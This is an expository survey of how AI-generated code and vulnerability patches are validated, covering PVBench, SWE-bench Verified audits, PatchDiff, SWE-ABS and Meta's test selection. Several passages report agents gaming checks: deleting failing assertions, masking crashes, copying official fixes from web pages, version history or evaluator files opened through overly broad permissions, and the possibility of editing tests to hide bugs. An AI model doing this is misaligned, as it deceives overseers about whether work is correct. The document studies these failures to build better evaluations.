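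A larger regression suite would not have caught this. The guard takes effect only when a number has reached the line that reads text, which is exactly when the old program crashed. The two patches behave identically on every input outside C, so any test that passed on the old program passes with both. Fuzzed variants of the attack would not help either if the checker, like PatchBench, lets a patch refuse any input that used to crash. PHP 8.2 would have been a better oracle than the unpatched 8.3 because it still handled the call correctly.

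### Four phases

Along with their fix, the developers added a small test file containing the call that crashed PHP, range(9.9, '0'), and the exact output they want, ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. Because the test compares the actual output with this list, it passes with the developers' patch and fails with the guard, which prints an error.

Le and colleagues put such tests at the end of a check with four phases:

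1. **Build.** The patched project must compile.
2. **PoC.** The original attack runs ten times, and none of the runs may end in a crash related to the vulnerability. An ordinary error exit is allowed.
3. **Regression suite.** The project's existing tests must pass.
4. **Developer's test.** The evaluator adds the developers' new tests to the patched code and runs the suite again.

The ten runs are meant to catch bugs that appear only sometimes, such as race conditions. If a bug shows up in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, while ten runs have about an 11% chance.

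Le and colleagues applied this check to 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects: 62 in Go, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust. They kept a bug only if the developers' patch passed all four phases. They compared models using OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with a limit of 30 minutes per bug. The agent received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC. The table shows the percentage of bugs for which each model's patch passed.

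| Model | PoC | Regression suite | Developer's test | Share of PoC passes that failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 | 32.7 |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the PoC for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the developer's test. Across the 734 results from all their experiments, Le and colleagues found only one patch that passed the developer's test but did not stop the PoC.

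They conclude that models are improving much faster at suppressing symptoms than at satisfying developers' tests, which holds from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5 but not across the whole series. Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the PoC pass rate rose by 12.5 points and the developer's-test pass rate by 16.9. The gap between the two rates narrowed but is still wide, at 29.5 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Newer models had replaced all three by December 2026.

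The regression results hardly vary because the unpatched program already passes these tests, so an agent that changed nothing would get a nearly perfect score. On the Go bugs, all 62 of Sonnet 4.0's patches passed the regression suite, but the PoC still worked after 19 of them. The suite is still worth running, since 3 of the same model's 25 patches for C and C++ failed it.

### How patches fail the developers' tests

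*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with older models. In March 2026 the team released PVBench, a set of 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, each with the tests the developers had added. They left out fixes that also added new features, because no agent could be expected to pass a test for a feature the old program lacked.

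Three repair systems (PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent) each ran with two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, five times on each vulnerability. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the PoC and passed the old tests. The developers' tests then rejected 1,250 of these, or 42.3%. The success rate of the best combination, PatchAgent with Sonnet 4, fell from 83.5% to 50.1%.

PVBench supports the later study, but the two are not fully independent. The papers share two authors, and PVBench includes all ten of the C and C++ projects that Le and colleagues used.

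Yu and colleagues compared the 1,250 rejected patches with the developers' fixes and sorted them into three types.

**Specification violations** (680 patches, 54.4%), such as PHP's guard, change the right part of the code but break a rule about how the program should behave.

Patches in the **incorrect root causes** category (515 patches, 41.2%) change a different function from the one the developers changed. In one case, a Python program deletes *_fields*, an attribute that lists the parts of a node in a syntax tree, and then creates a node. The interpreter crashes in a general routine for searching sequences, because the routine has received nothing to search. A generated patch made that routine return an error. The developers instead changed the code that creates the node, so that it gives an error when *_fields* is missing. According to Python's documentation, every concrete node class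 has this attribute.

**Poor code practice** (55 patches, 4.4%) covers patches that are in the right place and follow the specification but have other faults. One patch for the LLVM compiler checks for overflow by adding a positive size to a signed number and testing whether the result is larger than the original. Signed overflow is undefined in C++, so a compiler may assume it never happens and delete the check.

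Some bad patches also passed the developers' tests. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that had passed and judged 74.4% of them equivalent to the developers' fixes. Another 15.5% worked but were slower, used more memory or were harder to justify from the code. The remaining 172 patches (10.1%) were wrong. Some of these avoided an out-of-bounds access by allocating far more memory than the program needed. Others deleted the assertion that had failed, or changed a variable just before it so that the assertion would hold.

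### Tests that accept only one fix

A developer's test can also reject a good patch. Developers often create these tests by applying their own fix, running the attack on the program, and recording what happens. PHP, LLVM and several other projects in PVBench have scripts that do this. The recording includes the behavior the developers intended, but it may also include details that another correct patch doesn't need to reproduce.

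One of the PVBench vulnerabilities, in the XML library libxml2, involves a schema that declares an element as a substitute for itself. The developers' test compares the library's error message with a stored one containing the phrase "defines a circular substitution group", so a patch that detected the loop but described it in different words would fail. A test for Python passes only if a call with an invalid argument raises a TypeError, so a patch that raised a ValueError would fail. That requirement is easier to justify because Python programmers have a convention about which error to use, but an agent could still make a defensible choice and fail.

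The PVBench figures don't measure how often this happens, because all three categories for rejected patches are kinds of fault, and none covers valid alternatives. The category for incorrect root causes is especially doubtful because it depends on whether the patch changed the same function as the developers' fix, and some bugs can be fixed well in more than one function.

For 59 of the 209 vulnerabilities, at least one patch passed the basic tests, but no patch from any system or model passed the developers' tests. Yu and colleagues take such clusters as a sign that some vulnerabilities are inherently harder to repair. Overly strict tests would produce the same pattern, and someone would have to read the tests to find out which explanation is right.

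The two papers differ on the direction of the error. Le and colleagues call the pass rate on developers' tests a lower bound on patch quality, which assumes that the tests reject some good patches but accept no bad ones. Yu and colleagues call it an upper bound on the success rate, which assumes the opposite. Both kinds of error occur, so the pass rate is an estimate rather than a bound, and nobody has measured how many of the rejections are mistakes.

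The history of *PatchEval* shows that the problem is real. The benchmark contains 1,000 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, 230 of them with an environment for running security and functionality tests. Developers often mix security fixes with unrelated changes, so the two were separated by hand for the benchmark. In the original experiments, published in November 2025, the best system repaired 53 of the 230 vulnerabilities, or 23.0%.

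Some of the tests were still too narrow, which led to the July 2026 revision. Codex scores 83.9% on that version. Both the tests and the models changed between the two results, so the rise from 23.0% can't be attributed to either change alone. Running the old patches through the new tests would separate the two effects.

Loosening a test has risks too. The libxml2 test could accept any error message that identifies the faulty element with little loss, but if the PHP test accepted any error message in place of a crash, it would accept the guard. Whoever loosens a test needs the project's documentation, or someone who knows the project well, to tell which details of the expected output matter.

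### Keeping answers and tests out of the agent's reach

Passing a test is evidence that a patch is correct only to the extent that a wrong patch would be likely to fail. If a correct patch passes with probability r and a wrong one with probability w, a pass multiplies the odds that the patch is correct by r/w. If r is 0.9 and w is 0.3, the odds triple. If the agent can tailor its patch to the test, or change the test, w rises towards r and a pass provides almost no evidence.

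Even showing the agent the PoC has some of this effect. Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs with and without the PoC's source code. Access to the code raised the PoC pass rate from 69.4% to 95.2%, but raised the pass rate on the developer's test only from 41.9% to 48.4%. The share of PoC-passing patches that also passed the developer's test therefore fell from about 60% to about 51%. In C and C++, where most PoCs were files that the agent could not easily interpret, access to the PoC changed neither pass rate.

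In a benchmark built from old bugs, the agent may also find the developers' fix. Le and colleagues give three examples from runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- **On the web.** The agent was working on a Go package called xz, with web access switched on. After reading the bug description, it used its first four tool calls to fetch web pages, ending with the commit that had fixed the bug.
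- **In the project's history.** The description of a bug in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous HTML, said that an earlier issue had come back. The agent searched the version history for that issue and found a commit with the change it needed. A human programmer would have done the same.
- **In the evaluator's files.** An early version of the test setup gave the agent full permissions. For another PHP bug, it opened the directory that held the official patch and made identical edits.

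A copied fix may be a good patch but, like a memorised one, it is poor evidence of how the agent would do on a new bug. Six of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, including SEC-bench, the source of the mruby case, leave the full version history in place. Switching off web search is not enough to prevent copying, because an agent with a command line can download the fix in other ways.

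An agent that can edit the tests can hide new bugs as well as old ones. If an agent added the guard to PHP, wrote a test for range(9.9, '0') and then ran one of the scripts that record expected output, the fatal error would become the expected result. The new test would pass, and anyone who looked only at the test results would think the patch was fine.

Edits to tests can also make a good patch fail. In the Go web framework Fiber, the agent repaired a vulnerability correctly and then, as instructed, extended an existing test to cover it. The developers had rewritten the same test in their fix. When the evaluator tried to add their version, it conflicted with the agent's edits, and the evaluator counted the patch as a failure without running the test. In one complete run, such conflicts affected about 32% of the bugs.

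Le and colleagues changed their setup to prevent these problems. The agent now runs as an ordinary user and can reach the model but not the internet. The setup deletes the project's version history and starts a new one that contains only the faulty version. The official patch and the developers' tests are in a directory that only the evaluator can open. Before adding those tests, the evaluator restores every file they touch to its original state. If a test could not be added, Le and colleagues recommend recording that as an error in the evaluation, not in the patch.

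A new bug has no developer's test to hide, because developers write that test together with their fix. Yu and colleagues therefore accept that their method is better suited to evaluating repair systems than to checking patches as they arrive. A maintainer can still write a test with the correct output for the crashing input before looking at the agent's patch, and keep it where the agent can't change it. For GH-13094, the test needs only one call and ten numbers, but the maintainer has to know that PHP accepts a decimal and a string together.

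## SWE-bench: comparing accepted patches with the developers' own

SWE-bench tests agents on problems that programmers have already solved. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task pairs an *issue* (a problem report) with the *pull request* (a proposed set of edits) that resolved it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, then writes its own patch.

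The studies below all use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each, and removed those with vague issues or unfair tests. Scores on the subset became a standard part of new model announcements.

The tests come from the same pull request as the fix, so they are developers' tests, like the one for PHP's range(). Every task also has a fix that the developers accepted, so researchers can compare how that fix and the agent's patch behave on inputs that no existing test covers.

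### How an issue counts as resolved

Each task has two lists of named tests. Tests on the first list fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. Tests on the second list pass both before and after the fix. Grading a patch takes four steps:

1. The evaluator applies the agent's patch to the old code, along with the developers' changes to the test files.
2. It runs the test files that the developers changed.
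3. A short script reads the log to find out which tests passed.
4. The issue counts as resolved if every test on both lists passed.

The agent never sees these tests.

Step 2 leaves out much of the regression suite. SWE-bench never runs a test file that the developers left unchanged, even if the agent's patch breaks the code it covers. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured the effect on 877 accepted patches from three agents: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They ran every test file in each project, excluding tests that failed at random and tests of coding style, and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' patch passed. One of the 68 changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an older format. It failed a test of the matching decoder, apparently because the decoder could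 no longer read the encoded data.

Step 3 has faults too. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Django log in which a test's name was on one line and its result on the next, after the comment "Regression for #9362". The script recorded the comment as the test's name. Errors like this affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting the script revealed 79 patches that SWE-bench Verified had wrongly recorded as passing.

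### How PatchDiff finds differences

Running all the existing tests still leaves most inputs untried. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool. PatchBench compares outputs on fuzzed inputs, but PatchDiff has a language model read both patches and write tests aimed at the places where they differ. It works as follows:

1. PatchDiff skips any patch that is identical to the developers' patch apart from comments.
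2. It runs the project's tests on both patched versions and records the chain of calls from each test to any function that either patch changed.
3. In each chain, it picks the first function that belongs to the program itself. Developers' tests call this function directly, so the developers probably have definite expectations of it. PatchDiff keeps up to ten of these functions, preferring those with the shortest chains.
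4. For each function, the model GPT-4o mini receives both patches, the surrounding code and examples of the call chains. It reasons about how the patches differ, then writes a test file that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. It makes ten attempts.
5. If an attempt finds no difference and some of its tests fail with both patches, the model sees the results from the developers' version and corrects the tests, for up to two rounds.
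6. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times on both versions. It keeps the test if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

The last rule removes most tests that fail at random, but a test that failed 3.4% of the time on both versions would have about a 50% chance of being kept.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Running all the developers' tests had missed 215 of these. Wang and colleagues also tried two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 patches. Neither found any differences, whereas PatchDiff found one for 56 of the patches. This is weak evidence against general test generation, because Pynguin crashed on 93 of the patches, possibly because of a bug in Pynguin itself, and CoverUp produced tests for only 40.

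One of the differences was in SymPy, an algebra library. Its Point2D class represents a point in the plane and should reject imaginary coordinates, but with automatic evaluation off, it also rejected the point (1, 2). The check used a function that returns the imaginary part of a number, and with evaluation off, Python treated the result as true for every number. The developers changed the check to reject a coordinate only if its imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off.

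The developers' patch and the CodeStory agent's patch both accept the point (1, 2) and pass SWE-bench's tests. PatchDiff's test tries to create the point (i, 1) with evaluation off. The developers' patch raises an error, but CodeStory's creates the invalid point. The original code also rejected this point, so CodeStory's patch introduced a regression.

To see how the patches differed, Wang and colleagues compared a sample of 77 with the developers' fixes by hand:

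| How the agent's patch differed | Patches |
|---|---|
| It made the same change in a different way | 36 (46.8%) |
| It made an extra change | 21 (27.3%) |
| It had no change in common with the developers' patch | 16 (20.8%) |
| It left out a change | 4 (5.2%) |

Extra changes caused about five times as many differences as missing changes did. In 13 of the 21 patches with an extra change, the agent had added code to cover more situations, such as safety checks or handling for special inputs.

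The largest group includes a case where the developers' patch looks worse. Python writes a tuple with one element as (1,), but a SymPy function that turns Python objects into text was leaving out the comma. The developers' patch puts a comma before the closing bracket of every tuple, so the code as printed in the paper would turn an empty tuple into (,), which is not valid Python. LearnByInteract's patch leaves an empty tuple alone.

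### Wrong or merely different

Wang and colleagues then used the issue, the test results and the code to judge whether each of the 77 patches was correct. They found 22 certainly wrong, 4 certainly right and 51 impossible to decide.

Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions like the one in Point2D, where the program's earlier behaviour helps to show which behaviour is correct. Another six fixed the issue for some valid inputs but not others. Of the four correct patches, two differed from the developers' own only because the developers had included an unrelated change. The other two differed only on invalid inputs, for which the program has no defined behaviour.

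In the 51 undecided cases, the issue left the behaviour open. One concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library. A user could not save a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects, because the figure held a reference to its canvas, the object that draws it on the screen. CodeStory's patch removes the canvas before saving and leaves it empty after loading, whereas the developers' patch keeps it available. The issue does not specify whether the canvas should be available after loading. A user who needs it would call CodeStory's patch incomplete, but one who only wants to store the figure may never notice.

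Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, and that this inflated the agents' scores by about 6.4 percentage points. To get the 11%, they applied the sample's 28.6% to all 260 suspicious patches and added 23 that only the developers' tests had caught. This counts every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

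In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat a difference from the developers' patch as a reason to look closer, as Sarker and Lahiri do. They also point out that running more tests on a fixed set of patches can lower the number accepted but never raise it. A lower score after adding tests therefore doesn't show that the new tests are right.

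### Adding tests to the benchmark

UTBoost adds tests to the benchmark, so they can also be used on later patches. GPT-4o finds where in the project a new test belongs, narrowing from file to function to line, and writes 61 candidate sets of tests. UTBoost runs these on the developers' patch and the agent's. When the results differ, two of the paper's authors read the tests and both patches, and agree on whether the original tests were inadequate. They do not report an undecided category.

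Their main example comes from Seaborn, another plotting library. The issue asks for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. In the original test, x and y are missing from the same rows. A patch by an IBM agent deletes missing values from each column separately, then raises an error if the columns have different lengths, so it fails when a row is missing only x. If one row lacked x and another lacked y, the lengths would match, and the function would presumably fit a curve to mismatched pairs. The issue covers missing data in either column, so the patch is clearly wrong.

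UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents on the December 2024 leaderboard had 584 accepted patches for those tasks, 92 of which failed the new tests. The new tests and the corrected log script together exposed 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further by looking for weaknesses in the tests without waiting for an agent's patch to reveal them. They used GPT-5 throughout. The model reads the issue, the developers' patch and its tests, and writes more tests. It then looks for any that would reject a valid alternative patch, for instance by requiring the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.

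The next step finds relevant code that the tests miss. *Program slicing* starts from the lines that the developers' patch changed. It adds lines in the same function or class that either set the values those lines use or use the values those lines set. GPT-5 receives the lines from this set that the tests don't execute, and writes tests to reach them.

A test can execute a line without checking the result, so SWE-ABS also uses *mutants*, which are deliberately wrong versions of the developers' patch. GPT-5 writes up to two per task, and each must still pass the developers' tests. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy reads a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. The developers' fix accepts the word in any capitalization. A mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", the two spellings in the tests, and fails on "No".

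Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the developers' patch. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If a mutant is equivalent to the developers' patch but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test. On a random sample of 100 mutants, the automatic judgment agreed with human judgment 98% of the time.

The first and last steps helped most. The initial tests caught at least one accepted patch in 190 tasks. Targeting unexecuted lines raised the count to 198, and using mutants then raised it to 251, half the benchmark. For this benchmark at least, weak checks seem to have been a bigger problem than unexecuted code, although slicing within one function or class can miss effects elsewhere.

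Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The table shows the percentage of issues that six of the agents resolved, and their ranks among the 30.

| Agent and model | Original tests | Strengthened tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 62.2 | 1 → 5 |
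| live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4 | 65.4 | 2 → 1 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0 | 64.2 | 8 → 2 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4 | 58.0 | 14 → 19 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 20 → 11 |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 21 → 23 |

All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were all within 8.4 points of each other, or 42 tasks, so a few rejected patches could move an agent several places.

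UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, in 10 tasks. UTBoost originally found 26 such tasks using patches from an older set of agents, which probably made some mistakes that the newer ones avoid.

### How many of the rejected patches were wrong

Some of the rejections are hard to dispute. Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, has a function that turns parsed Python back into text. Sonar's agent, running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote a patch that makes the function print A[()] as A[], which is a syntax error.

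The paper's leading example is more debatable. The issue is a request for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. The agents left out this conversion in 25 accepted patches, which fail the new test because it uses a number as the password. The paper's summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords. A maintainer could call this a bug or say that passwords should already be text.

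Yu, Cao and colleagues knew that their tests might be too strict, so they inspected them for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests tied to details of the developers' patch. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest when it tried to display certain values. The developers' fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test failed any patch that didn't apply the same limit. The team corrected or removed such tests before producing the figures above. Leaving out all 53 tasks reduces the number of rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, a rejection rate of 15.2%.

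The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues note, that is a share of tasks. It does not measure how many good patches the tests rejected. The team also read 100 rejected patches and labelled 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes and the rest as less common errors. As with PVBench in the previous section, no category covered valid alternative fixes.

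PatchDiff's 51 undecided cases out of 77 make me doubt that all 2,184 rejected patches were wrong. The proportion does not apply directly to SWE-ABS, because PatchDiff prompts its model for any difference between two patches, while SWE-ABS prompts for tests of what the issue requires. But both use the developers' patch as the reference for behaviour that the issue may not specify.

### Tests that reject correct patches

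SWE-bench's original tests can also be too strict. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and evidence that models had seen the answers in training.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly of kinds that make correct patches fail:

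- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require details of the implementation that the issue does not mention. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The issue never gives that name, so a patch that solves the problem without such a function fails before any test runs.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for extra features. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues, but the task describes only one of them, and its tests cover all three.
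- **Other faults (5.1%)** did not fit either group.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Overly strict tests are likely to be common in such tasks. Tests that accept wrong patches are more likely in tasks that models pass, which the audit mostly left out. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full benchmark is faulty even if the other 362 tasks are sound.

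The evidence about training is that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the developers' fix, or details of it, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not ask for. The model's reasoning included the idea that a later version of Django might have added it. A model that has memorized the fix has an advantage over one that only solves the issue when the tests require details the issue leaves out.

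### What the projects' maintainers would accept

When an issue is vague, a project's maintainers know better than outside researchers what the project should do. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest.

According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated patches for 95 issues. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The main analysis used only patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and counted the rest as failures. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. Nobody told them which patches came from people, though they may have recognised some.

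They reviewed the patches on GitHub and either accepted each one or requested changes, giving the main reason. They could not run the projects' automatic checks on such old code. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because it had not asked the models to write any.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the models' SWE-bench scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent reviews.

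This does not mean that half of the patches were wrong. The maintainers chose from three main reasons for rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not resolve the issue properly or had bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damaged something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code was too long, for example, or did not follow the project's conventions.

Only the first two concern whether a patch is complete and preserves behaviour. The proportions varied between models. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests than its predecessor's, but more of those passing patches had faults in core functionality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in that area.

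METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study is also too small to show whether the gap is growing. The gap appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when they were released.

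METR's study and OpenAI's audit seem to conflict on how often strict tests reject valid patches. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench's tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI had selected tasks that were difficult for a model. Accepting invalid patches raises a score and rejecting valid ones lowers it, so an average score could be about right even though the tests misjudge many individual patches.

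Even experienced reviewers disagree about whether a patch is correct. In an earlier experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches from automatic repair systems, and all five agreed on 118.

### Where the benchmark stands now

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing as a measure of the best models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty, but by May 2026 its *SWE-bench Verified* page labelled the benchmark "Flawed". Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these studies, so the error rates above describe patches from older models.

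When OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But the harder tasks did not come with better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues had already strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 tasks and found that, in 97 of them, at least one previously accepted patch failed the new tests.

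OpenAI withdrew its recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, again largely because of overly strict tests and vague instructions. The audit also checked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. An automatic review, with a researcher making the final decision, found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while human engineers put the figure at 9.4%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying fixes from the projects' version histories.

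OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. It argues that pull requests are poor material for benchmarks because their tests check one particular change, and much of what the developers wanted may be in their discussions with each other.

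## Side effects in a large codebase: how Meta tests each change

SWE-bench skips much of a project's regression suite, so a patch can pass and still break something elsewhere. A small project can prevent this by running every test on every change, but Meta has too many tests and changes to do that. It keeps the code for its mobile apps and its servers in one repository, where an iPhone app and a backend service may share the same library, so a small edit can affect distant parts of the codebase. When Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues described the system at Facebook, as Meta was then called, in *Predictive Test Selection* (2018), developers were submitting tens of thousands of changes to the mobile code every week, and each could affect about 10,000 tests. At 30,000 changes a week, running every affected test would require 300 million test runs.

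### Following the dependencies

*Regression test selection* means picking, from the tests a project already has, the ones that a change could affect. Facebook's basic method used information that its build system needed anyway. Developers divide the code into small units, and each unit lists the source files and other units it depends on. Tests are units too. The selection then takes four steps:

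1. Build a *dependency graph* with a node for every source file, library and test, and an arrow from A to B wherever B directly depends on A.
2. Mark the files that the change edits.
3. Follow the arrows from the marked files, marking every node along the way, until there are no new nodes to mark.
4. Run every marked test.

Suppose a calendar library uses a file that formats dates, and two tests use the library, one for the calendar and one for reminders. An edit to the file marks both tests. It doesn't mark a test of the photo viewer, which uses neither the file nor the library, so that test can be skipped because the edit can't affect it.

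A test selection method is *safe* if it picks every test whose execution the edit could affect. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) takes this definition from older literature. Facebook's method was safe with respect to the build because the build system isolated each unit from everything it had not declared, so an undeclared dependency would make the build fail.

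This guarantee covers only build dependencies. If a program reads a setting from a server when it starts, changing that setting doesn't touch a source file, so the graph selects no tests. If one service calls another over the network, each can be built without the other, so no arrow connects them. The same problem arises when separate programs share a data format. If the session encoder and decoder in the previous section's Django example had been in separate programs, a dependency graph would not have selected the decoder's test when the encoder changed. Retraining a machine-learning model also changes behaviour without an edit that appears in the graph.

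Safe selection also picks far too many tests, because nearly every product depends on a few low-level libraries. According to Facebook's *Predictive test selection*, a blog post about the same system, safe selection picked as many as a quarter of all available tests for an average change to the mobile code. Almost 99.9% of the selected tests passed.

A finer graph, connecting classes or functions instead of whole units, would select fewer tests. But a program can use *reflection* to choose a class at run time from a name stored as text, and a tool that follows references in the code may miss that connection. Calls between programming languages are also hard to follow. Another option is to record which classes each test loads when it runs, but that record describes the code before the change, and even a small edit can make a test run different code.

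### Predicting which tests will fail

Facebook built a system that estimates how likely each test is to fail and skips those unlikely to fail. The predictor is a set of decision trees trained on three months of test results. For each pair of a change and a test, it uses features such as the types of file edited, how often those files had changed recently, how often the test had failed recently, and the distance between the file and the test in the dependency graph. It returns a score between 0 and 1. The system runs every dependent test that scores above a threshold, plus a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones.

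To find out what the predictor missed, Facebook ran all the dependent tests on a sample of close to a quarter of the changes, using machines that were idle at off-peak hours. It retrained the predictor every week. Machalica and colleagues report two measures of success:

- **Test recall** is the share of all failing tests that the system selected. It was above 95%.
- **Change recall** is the share of faulty changes for which the system selected at least one failing test. It was above 99.9%.

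Change recall is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to stop it. The two top-scoring tests alone caught about 70% of faulty changes. The system ran less than a third of the dependent tests and halved the number of machines needed.

A change counts as faulty here only if an existing test fails on it. Side effects that no test covers are not counted in either figure, so 99.9% is not the share of side effects that Facebook caught. The company could also tolerate some misses because it ran every test on the newest version of the code every few hours. These full runs mostly caught a different problem, pairs of changes that passed separately but failed together. A team that copied the test selection without the full runs would have no later check for either problem.

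### Tests written to fail

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new tests for each risky change to try to find side effects that no existing test covers. Most generated tests are *hardening tests*, which pass when they are written and guard against later mistakes. A *catching test* passes on the old code and fails on the changed code, so it can't be added to the test suite with the change and must either lead to a fix or be discarded.

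The main version of the pipeline works as follows:

1. A model trained on past changes flags the riskiest changes of the previous day.
2. Overnight, a language model reads each flagged change with its title and summary, infers what the author intended, and lists ways in which the attempt could have gone wrong.
3. For each risk, it writes a mutant by adding that mistake to the old code.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutant.
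5. The system runs these tests on the real change. A test that fails is a *weak catch*: it shows that behaviour changed, but not that the change was a mistake.
6. Automatic filters score each weak catch, and an engineer reviews the most promising ones.
7. The engineer asks the author of the change whether the new behaviour is intended.

A simpler version, called "dodgy diff", skips the inferred intention and treats the change itself as the mutant. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a submitted change.) Becker and colleagues compared both with generators that saw only the old code:

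| Method | Tests written | Weak catches | Changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test that passes on the old code | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
| Tests that catch random mutants of the old code | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
| Inferred intention and risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

The paper concludes that generators aware of the change produce about four times as many weak catches as hardening methods. That holds for the mutant-based method in the table and for another that had to cover new lines. However, dodgy diff barely beats the simplest method, and only the version that infers an intention is clearly ahead.

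#### Intended or accidental

Any bug fix changes behaviour for the inputs in C, so a catching test may fail because the patch works. Meta uses two kinds of filter to separate these failures from those caused by unintended changes.

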